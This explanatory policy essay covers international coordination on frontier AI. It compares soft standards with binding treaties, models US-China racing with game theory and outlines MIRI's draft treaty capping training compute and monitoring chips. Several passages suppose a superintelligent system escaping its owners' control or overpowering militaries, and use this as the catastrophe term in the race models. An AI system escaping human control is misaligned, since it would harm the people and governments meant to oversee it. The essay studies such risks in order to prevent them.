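# When should international coordination on AI move from shared standards to binding limits?

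## What is the difference between AI standards and binding limits?

Governments coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) through summits, declarations, technical networks and meetings at the United Nations. Nearly everything they have agreed to so far is either standard-setting or soft law. Standard-setting means agreeing on common technical methods, tests, definitions or good practice, which each state applies at home without outside enforcement. Soft law covers international commitments with no legal force, such as declarations and principles. Some researchers, officials and AI developers argue that states should at some point accept binding limits, which are legally binding international restrictions on what states and companies may build or run. The strictest form would be an arms-control-style agreement, which adds verification (ways for parties to check each other's compliance) and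 consequences for breach.

The argument is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models with software that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10^25 FLOP, for example, takes ten trillion trillion operations. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, though better methods can achieve the same ability with fewer operations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

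Many calls for strict limits are motivated by the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The US government has used the word for AI in general since September 2026, but the proposals for strict limits use it in the narrower sense.

AI risks cross borders because a trained model is a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it in another country, and a company that guards the file can still sell access over the internet to users almost anywhere. If a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen, the victims may live far from the developer and the government that regulates it. A state that restricts AI on its own also puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rules burden its own developers while foreign ones carry on.

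### From shared tests to verified limits

AI standards are a light form of coordination in which states agree on shared tests and definitions. If two national institutes measure a model's hacking skill with different tests, neither can make much use of the other's result, so both gain from using the same method. Once a standard has spread, it is in each state's own interest to keep using it.

Information exchange is a slightly greater commitment. States tell each other what their tests found or what they have learned about a risk, and some of that information is commercially or militarily sensitive. Incident notification goes further, because a state commits to warn others promptly when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. An incident channel between the United States and China would be an example. Notification is embarrassing for the state and sometimes exposes a weakness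 that an adversary could use. It can also be legally binding. In 1986, within months of the Chernobyl accident, states concluded a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it did not require any state to close a reactor.

Declarations usually come next on the list because heads of government endorse them, which gives them political weight. But many declarations require less of a state than a promise to report incidents would.

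The next step is a binding duty without inspection, where a state accepts a treaty obligation but remains the main judge of whether it has complied. The strictest option is a verified limit with penalties, which combines a ban or ceiling, a way for the parties to detect violations, and an agreed response to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement of this kind.

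Most proposals for new international AI institutions stop well short of binding limits. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. Only the enforcement model is mainly for policing limits. According to the review, the lighter models still deserve serious attention because a norm-setting body can establish informal standards even when negotiations over a control regime stall, and states sometimes follow them.

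### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three dimensions along which international agreements vary. A single scale from light to heavy is convenient, but it combines them.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds states, making their conduct under it subject to international legal rules and procedures. Precision is how clearly the rules define what states must or must not do. For example, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP is more precise than a rule that "developers shall test their models appropriately", once the parties agree on how to count FLOP. Delegation is the authority states give third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to implement and interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

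Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. Technical standards are typically precise but not obligatory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rates high on all three dimensions, and the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, rates low on all three. Abbott and colleagues rate the US–Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The superpowers did not submit their disputes to a court, and each monitored the other with its own satellites and, later, its own inspectors. An AI agreement modelled on these treaties therefore need not involve a powerful world agency, although some proposals include one.

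The three dimensions do not cover how much an agreement demands. Abbott and colleagues deliberately treat the stringency of a rule as separate from its legal form, noting that a nonbinding declaration could have exactly the same substance as a treaty. Anyone asking whether states should accept *limits* therefore needs a fourth dimension, which political scientists often call the depth of an agreement: how far a state must depart from what it would have done anyway.

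A binding agreement can restrict countries less than an informal one, as the history of nuclear testing shows. From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons with no treaty or other legal obligation to do so. This moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests. The treaty the three countries concluded in 1963 was binding and quite precise, but it covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground testing went on for decades.

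### A binding treaty that demands little

One AI treaty also shows a gap between legal form and content. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

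The convention's duties are legally binding. Parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and several other matters, and they may not make reservations, except for one allowed to federal states. But "maintain" means that a state need not do anything new where its existing law already covers a point, and phrases such as "as appropriate" recur throughout. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. The EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its AI Act, which it had passed before signing the convention.

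The exemptions in the Council of Europe convention matter more. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope altogether. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A limit on frontier AI would probably have to apply during training, well before release, and the research exemption removes most of that stage from the convention's scope. However, AI with both security and other uses remains covered, according to the convention's explanatory report as described in Hogan Lovells' *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights*.

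The convention also contains no specific prohibitions. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it may decide that neither is needed. The law firm Homburger reads the text the same way in *Swiss AI Regulation*, finding no specific prohibitions and only a requirement to consider whether regulation is necessary.

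Each party sets up or designates its own body to oversee compliance, and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. There are no international inspectors or penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member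 states. Switzerland is one example of the pace. Homburger expected a draft implementing law to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026, and Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence* now schedules that consultation for spring 2027. China has not signed the convention and cannot join yet. Because it is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the drafting, it must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited with the consent of every existing party.

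On Abbott and colleagues' scheme, the AI convention would rate high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. They give the same rating to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which states followed two years later with the Montreal Protocol and its precise, elaborate rules on substances that destroy ozone. The AI convention could also lead to stronger limits, since its preamble foresees further instruments on specific issues, though an amendment to the convention itself takes effect only once every party has accepted it. But legalization does not always increase. Abbott and colleagues also mention the whaling regime, where it stayed roughly constant, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, where it fell. They take no position on whether more legalization is better, and nothing in their account suggests that soft agreements harden by themselves.

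### Where existing arrangements fall

The AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023, are among the least binding forms of coordination. The latest, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations and described the agreement as nonbinding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Agreements with many members tend to require little, and it is hard to see what any signatory to this one would have to do differently.

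The network of national AI institutes does the most technical work. It began in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK government presented as a renewed focus on measurement.

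This is standard-setting in the strict sense, and states compete to have their own methods adopted. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that the network had reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing that reflected much of the American institute's own work, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. How a shared test is then used depends on domestic law, which is permissive in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

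The G7's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a framework for AI developers to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. G7 members updated it in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, where executives of several AI companies joined a working lunch. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' published texts did not mention the process. The leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents, which would go further than having developers report on their own good practice.

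The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first AI forum in which all 193 member states had a seat. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Consultations before the first session drew over 1,500 written submissions and revealed a disagreement about the forum's purpose. Governments ranked capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The forum seems unlikely to produce strict limits if its member governments do not put safety first.

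The dialogue draws on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Their first report contained no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The IPCC, the international climate panel, works on the same principle. A panel like this doesn't restrict anyone, but it could help a later treaty considerably by establishing facts that rival governments accept.

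China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which again falls short of binding limits.

The table compares these arrangements with three older treaties on the four dimensions. The legal ratings for the older treaties come from Abbott and colleagues. The other ratings are judgements, and someone else might reasonably rate a few of them slightly higher or lower.

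| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Change of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | None | Low | None | Close to none |
| Network of AI institutes | None | Moderate | None | Small |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | None | Moderate | Low | Small |
| UN dialogue | None | Low | Low | Close to none |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | High | Low | Low | Small |
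| Vienna Ozone Convention, 1985 | High | Low | Low | Small |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | High | High | Low | Large |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low | Large, in the stricter ones |

The Council of Europe convention and the Montreal Protocol differ only in precision and in the last column of the table. Calls for "a binding treaty on AI" can therefore mislead, because a government could fully meet them by ratifying an agreement that changes little for its AI companies, army and research laboratories.

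### Trigger, desirability and plausibility

Disputes over heavier agreements often mix three separate questions. The first is about the trigger, the threshold or event that brings binding limits into force. The second is about desirability, whether an agreement that states reached and kept would leave the world better off than the alternatives. The third is about plausibility, whether states could in practice reach and keep such an agreement.

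The objection that China or the United States would never sign an agreement is about plausibility. It may be right, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be bad. A new model that can help design a pathogen could be a trigger for a treaty, but it would still be unclear whether the proposed treaty would reduce the danger or whether anyone would comply with it.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could allow inspectors to enter any laboratory or data centre, including military ones, at a few hours' notice. If every state complied, nearly everyone would be safer, and the loss to legitimate research would probably be small. But such a ban is very unlikely. States have banned biological weapons since the 1970s without ever agreeing on a system of inspection, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, though far milder, excludes defence entirely.

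A treaty that capped training compute at a hundred times what any developer expects to use before the treaty expires would be binding and precise, but it would not affect any planned model. The United States and China might well sign it, since neither would have to cancel anything, and there would be little need for inspectors because neither would have a reason to cheat. The treaty could even do harm if governments then treated the matter as settled, or if developers took the cap as official approval for everything below it.

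## When does cooperation on AI need enforcement?

An agreement needs no enforcement if no party could do better by breaking it while the others comply. This is true of trivial agreements, such as a compute cap that no developer expects to reach, but also of some very useful ones, such as agreements on shared technical standards. Other agreements collapse unless cheating is penalized. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to identify which agreements need enforcement.

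Enforcement here means anything that leaves a party worse off for breaking the agreement than for keeping it. Trade sanctions would count, and so would the other side abandoning the agreement in response.

### Coordination, the prisoner's dilemma and assurance

In a coordination game, each side gains from doing the same thing as the other. Once most of Western Europe had settled on one railway gauge, a country that built its tracks to a different width mainly hurt itself. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) calls such arrangements self-enforcing for this reason. He also gives the example of air traffic control, where pilots on international flights must speak enough English to talk to the controllers.

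States can still disagree sharply about which standard to adopt. The US standards agency has promised to advocate for American interests in the network of AI institutes, which is normal in a coordination game. According to Stein, such conflict makes an agreement harder to reach, but nobody has to police the agreement once it exists. A state that dislikes the standard has no reason to break it secretly. It would abandon the standard openly and hope that the others did the same.

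In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had complied. Stein's main example is SALT, the US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Agreements in such situations have to define cheating, make it observable and set out how the parties will monitor each other.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, and a state may race only because it expects its rival to. Stein classifies extradition as an assurance game. Some countries hand over fugitives on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others first want a treaty, which they need only to assure them that the other side will reciprocate.

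Much of the disagreement about AI treaties comes down to whether the competition between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, call it a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. Hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Part of the "stag" they have in mind is avoiding mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other. That seems right, since neither government would gain from an accidental war. But a limit on frontier training could have a different structure, because a government might gain a lot by exceeding it.

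In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of international cooperation. The number of states, repetition and the distribution of power affect coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas differently, so institutions that suit one may not suit the other.

An issue can also change from one kind of game to another. Stein describes how states used to share the shortwave radio band by registering whichever frequencies were free. This worked because they mostly wanted to avoid interfering with each other. As the band filled up, some newer states found that they would rather cause interference than have no frequency at all, and registration was no longer enough. Something similar could happen to AI tests. A government has little reason to misreport the result of a shared test of hacking skill while the test only provides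 information. If a high score barred a model from release, it would have a motive to report a lower one.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting issues into separate games, because he thinks states nearly always bargain over terms first and then face the problem of enforcing them. If they expect a deal to last a long time, the stronger threat of future retaliation makes it easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees a bargaining problem of this type, arguing that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

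### Why high compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaties. Scholars known as the managerial school concluded from this that enforcement matters little. In their view, breaches usually come from vague wording, a government's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They therefore recommend clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and see hardly any role for punishment.

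Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to sign, so a clean compliance record may only show that a treaty required little change in their behavior. Governments avoid negotiating agreements that they expect to see broken. The paper compares this to a school board member who finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals play just as accurately as the rest. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

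Their model of a tariff treaty quantifies this. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side would answer a breach with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of never cooperating again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, particularly how much governments care about the future.

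Arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, roughly in line with what both superpowers were planning. They even doubt that the Montreal Protocol, usually counted among the most demanding environmental treaties, changed behaviour as much as its strict rules would suggest. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified it, and research they cite suggests it largely recorded reductions that polluters were already willing to make.

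Trade rules became deeper in the 1990s as their enforcement became stronger. Under the old system, a country accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization made retaliation automatic unless the offender ended the breach or paid compensation, or every member objected.

The START treaty is an exception, since it cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by 40% with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that the treaty changed less than it appears to have, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but their argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. It's still a good reason for caution about AI. If every member of the network of AI institutes adopts the same testing methods, that will be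 weak evidence that any of their governments would stop a training run it badly wanted to finish.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two states can each race to build more capable AI or restrain themselves. Leaving catastrophe aside, each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

A catastrophe, such as losing control of a very capable system, costs each state 100, whoever caused it. The risk is zero if both restrain. It is *p* if one races and one percentage point higher if both do. Since a catastrophe costs 100, each percentage point of risk takes 1 off a state's expected payoff. With *p* in percentage points, a state can expect the following:

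| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 3 | 0 − *p* |
| **It races** | 10 − *p* | 5 − (*p* + 1) = 4 − *p* |

Mutual restraint is better than a mutual race only if *p* is above 1% (3 > 4 − *p*). A state that expects the other to show restraint will want to do the same only if *p* is above 7% (3 > 10 − *p*).

**Below 1%**, no deal is worth having. Both states prefer racing together to restraining together.

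**From 1% to 7%**, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 4%, for example, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 0 if both race, so both would gain from a deal. But a state that cheated alone would get 6, so the deal needs a penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by more than 3. At *p*%, the penalty must exceed 7 − *p*.

The penalty for cheating could simply be a return to racing. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and the victim responds a year after the cheating starts. At 4%, the cheater gains 3 in the first year and then loses 3 in each year of mutual racing, so one year of racing erases the gain. At 2%, it gains 5 and then loses only 1 a year, so erasing the gain takes five years. This makes a deal harder to enforce when the states think the danger is small.

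The threat of later punishment fails if a short lead decides the race for good, because there would be no later chance to punish anyone. Stein similarly argues that in security generally, cooperation through repetition requires interactions with no known end, and states worry that they might not survive long enough to retaliate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI restraint and its verification, suggests that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, but that false findings and monitoring results visible to only one side could make it harder.

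When *p* is above 7%, the states are in an assurance game. At 10%, a state that cheats alone gets 0 instead of 3, so the deal needs no penalty. But each state needs to see that the other is restraining itself, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. At any value of *p*, a state whose rival is racing gets 4 more by joining than by staying out, since the rival has already created nearly all the risk and joining adds only one percentage point. Two governments could therefore keep racing even if both thought the race had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

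If a state thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when *q* is at least 4/(*p* − 3). The state must be 80% sure of the other's restraint if the risk *p* is 8%, 50% sure if it is 11%, and 20% sure if it is 23%. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Monitoring could provide that confidence without either government having to trust the other's intentions.

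Negotiators can also lower the 7% threshold above which restraint is stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends seeking the type of agreement that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. If early detection cut the payoff for racing alone from 10 to 6, for example, the threshold would fall to 3%.

### When states disagree about the risk

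Expert estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely, so two governments may well use different values of *p*. The lower estimate determines which band they are in. Suppose state A puts the risk at 10% and state B puts it at 4%. A would keep a deal as long as it could see that B was keeping it too, but B would gain 3 by cheating. The agreement therefore needs a penalty against B alone, though B may find it humiliating to sign a treaty that says so.

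If B thinks the risk is only 0.5%, it prefers a mutual race, which it values at 3.5, to the deal, which it values at 3. A values the race at −6, so it has reason to compensate B for joining the deal. A transfer worth 7 that stopped as soon as B cheated would be enough to persuade B to join and comply, because B would get 10 from complying and 9.5 from cheating. A would be left with −4, which is still better than the race. In practice, the transfer might be access to chips or markets.

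A government can also be wrong about what the other believes. If governments A and B both put the risk at 10% but A thinks B puts it at 4%, A will expect B to cheat and will race first. Shared findings from the UN's scientific panel could make this mistake less likely.

Finally, each state may think its own AI project is safer than its rival's. A government that put the risk at 15% if its rival raced and 3% if it raced itself would cheat on the deal despite being very worried, because its payoff from racing alone would be 7. Better safety research might then make an agreement harder to keep, if only one side had it or believed that it did.

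### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Teams compete to build a very powerful AI first, and precautions slow them down. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, competition in the model leads teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse.

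Verification is meant to provide a different kind of information from the kind in that last result. Learning that a rival is just behind gives a state a reason to hurry. Verification would tell the state whether its rival has stopped, and if so, the state has a reason to stop too. Unfortunately, an inspector checking whether the rival has stopped might also find out how far behind it is.

Roussel and colleagues build on this model. Their players are two states that either race to superintelligence or pause, and losing control can be worse than winning is good. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state whose rival is pausing will pause as well if

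*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Here *C* is the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). *s* is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85. *L* is the state's chance of losing if both sides do the same thing. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures technological uncertainty.

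For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, meaning that a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Either doubling the uncertainty or reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the threshold to about 0.8. Above a second threshold, about 8.9 in the original case, each state would pause even if the other raced. This never happens in the worked example above. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues let the winner's own precautions determine the risk, so a careful state that still wins prevents the catastrophe.

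They also write that racing dominates when the two sides are close, because the temptation to sprint is strongest then. An essay in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is. The formula supports Lawfare on whether a mutual pause would last, because the state that is behind has more to gain by cheating, and its threshold rises from 1.6 at parity towards 4.2 as the leader's advantage grows. But parity also makes a race harder to stop once it has begun, since a leader with a large margin is more willing to pause alone. Close rivals therefore have the most to gain from good monitoring.

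Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume. Their evidence that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising comes mostly from open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. It shows growing concern, but not whether any government now values avoiding a catastrophe above winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

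Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. They also argue that a system able to overpower a superpower's military would be extremely dangerous to its owner if control failed, and that a race leaves less time to prevent such a failure. Even if control held, they add, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

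Katzke and Futerman see the AI race as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the state it betrays gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument only works with the payoffs given here.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

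Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest where they claim that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown is enough for both states to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. The danger also has to outweigh the prize for racing alone, and a decisive military advantage would be a very large prize. If that prize were 50 in the worked example instead of 10, restraint would be stable only when *p*, the chance of disaster, was above 47%. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a state which only wants to survive gains little from dominating a rival that is visibly restraining itself. If the prize were 3, the same as for mutual restraint, any risk at all would be enough. Whether a small risk is enough therefore depends on whether the leading governments want security or supremacy, and they could well want some of each.

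Katzke and Futerman also explain why a fearful state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, even without wanting supremacy itself. A credible way to lower the 20% risk below 10% would change its decision.

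Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the worked example, each state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race once *p* is above 1%. But each state controls only its own restraint, and keeping to it without a threat of punishment is rational only when *p* is above 7%. The case for an AI treaty without enforcement therefore requires showing that restraint is rational for each state without that threat, not just that each prefers mutual restraint to a race.

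The opposing view is that states care about their relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival continues, so both cut their precautions to the minimum. But the formula leaves out catastrophes that would harm both sides, which makes this result easier to reach.

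To include both concerns in the worked example, suppose each state counts half of the other's gains as its own loss and half of the other's losses as its own gain. Mutual restraint still beats a mutual race above 1%, but the threshold for restraint without enforcement rises from 7% to 17%. If states cared only about the gap between them, there would be no threshold, because a catastrophe that hurt both equally would leave the gap unchanged. Stein reaches the same conclusion about purely competitive states, which have no common interest for an agreement to protect. It's hard to believe that any government is indifferent to its own destruction, but fairly modest rivalry is enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

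### Companies and additional states

Nearly all these models treat a country as one player, although companies build most frontier AI. A company may have less to lose than its country. If a firm lost 20 instead of 100 in a catastrophe, because it can lose only its own value, and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would voluntarily keep to a mutual pause only when *p* was above 35%. Governments can fine a company or shut it down, but no authority can do the same to the United States or China. A treaty could therefore leave enforcement against companies to national law. This assumes the government wants to enforce the law, and Roussel and colleagues point out that elections push governments towards short-term goals.

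In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a constant rate. If capabilities exceed that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When neither firm is ahead, they pause if their capabilities are not too far above the safe level, but race beyond a certain point.

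A likely explanation for this is that, in the model, each further step in capability adds no more risk than the one before, and often less. When capability is furthest ahead of safety, the danger is greatest, but a pause prevents less additional danger and safety takes longer to catch up. The same reasoning applies to states. In the worked example, all the risk disappears if both show restraint. If some of it remained regardless, only the avoidable part would count towards the 7 points. Waiting until AI is more dangerous before negotiating a pause could therefore make the pause harder to sustain.

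A third or fourth state complicates matters further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, notes that the real race may include private actors and smaller states. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to reduce the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. If one racer can ruin a deal, a state has to be confident that all the others will comply. With two states and a risk of 8%, the required chance that the other complies was 80%, so a 90% chance is enough. With five states that each independently have a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four others comply is only 66%.

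Punishment also becomes harder to use as an agreement gains members. If one of five states cheats and the rest return to racing, they harm each other as well as the cheater, so they may prefer to overlook a small breach. Sanctions aimed only at the cheater avoid this, but they work best against weak countries. For now, two-player models are a reasonable approximation because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. They will become less accurate if better methods let other countries build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

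## What would an arms-control-style agreement on AI contain?

The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen articles of treaty text, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version in July 2026.

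The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which its proponents think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody could train much more capable ones. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the rules limit things that inspectors can count or see, mainly computing power, chips and research projects.

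### A coalition run by two countries

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join later. At first, they would be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could amend the treaty for all members. The other states in the treaty could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI agreement can work without both countries and that a small council can act quickly.

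A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the technical rules. In an emergency, its director-general could change the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Requiring both countries to agree makes some rules stricter and others weaker. A training run above the monitoring threshold needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either country can stop it. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of cheating, also needs both countries' approval on the Council. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

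To make up for some of this, both countries would verify compliance themselves, using satellites and other intelligence, and both would receive everything the Technical Body learned. Between the two, the agreement would work much like the US–Soviet arms treaties, with precise and binding rules but no outside judge. Smaller members would be in a weaker position, since the Council could order inspections and call for sanctions against them without their consent.

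### Limits on training

Developers need no permission for training runs below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Between that threshold and the cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show the Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it will use, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Training above the cap is illegal, although the Technical Body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

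Developers were already well past the 10^24 FLOP cap when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and they describe all their numbers as guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

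Existing models need a separate rule. Developers have published the files of many of them, so a treaty can't realistically stop people from running them. It might stop people from greatly improving them, so the draft caps further training of any model older than the agreement at 10^23 FLOP.

### Chips and research

Nobody can enforce a cap on training without knowing where the computing power is. Each member would have to bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) into declared facilities under continuous monitoring within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

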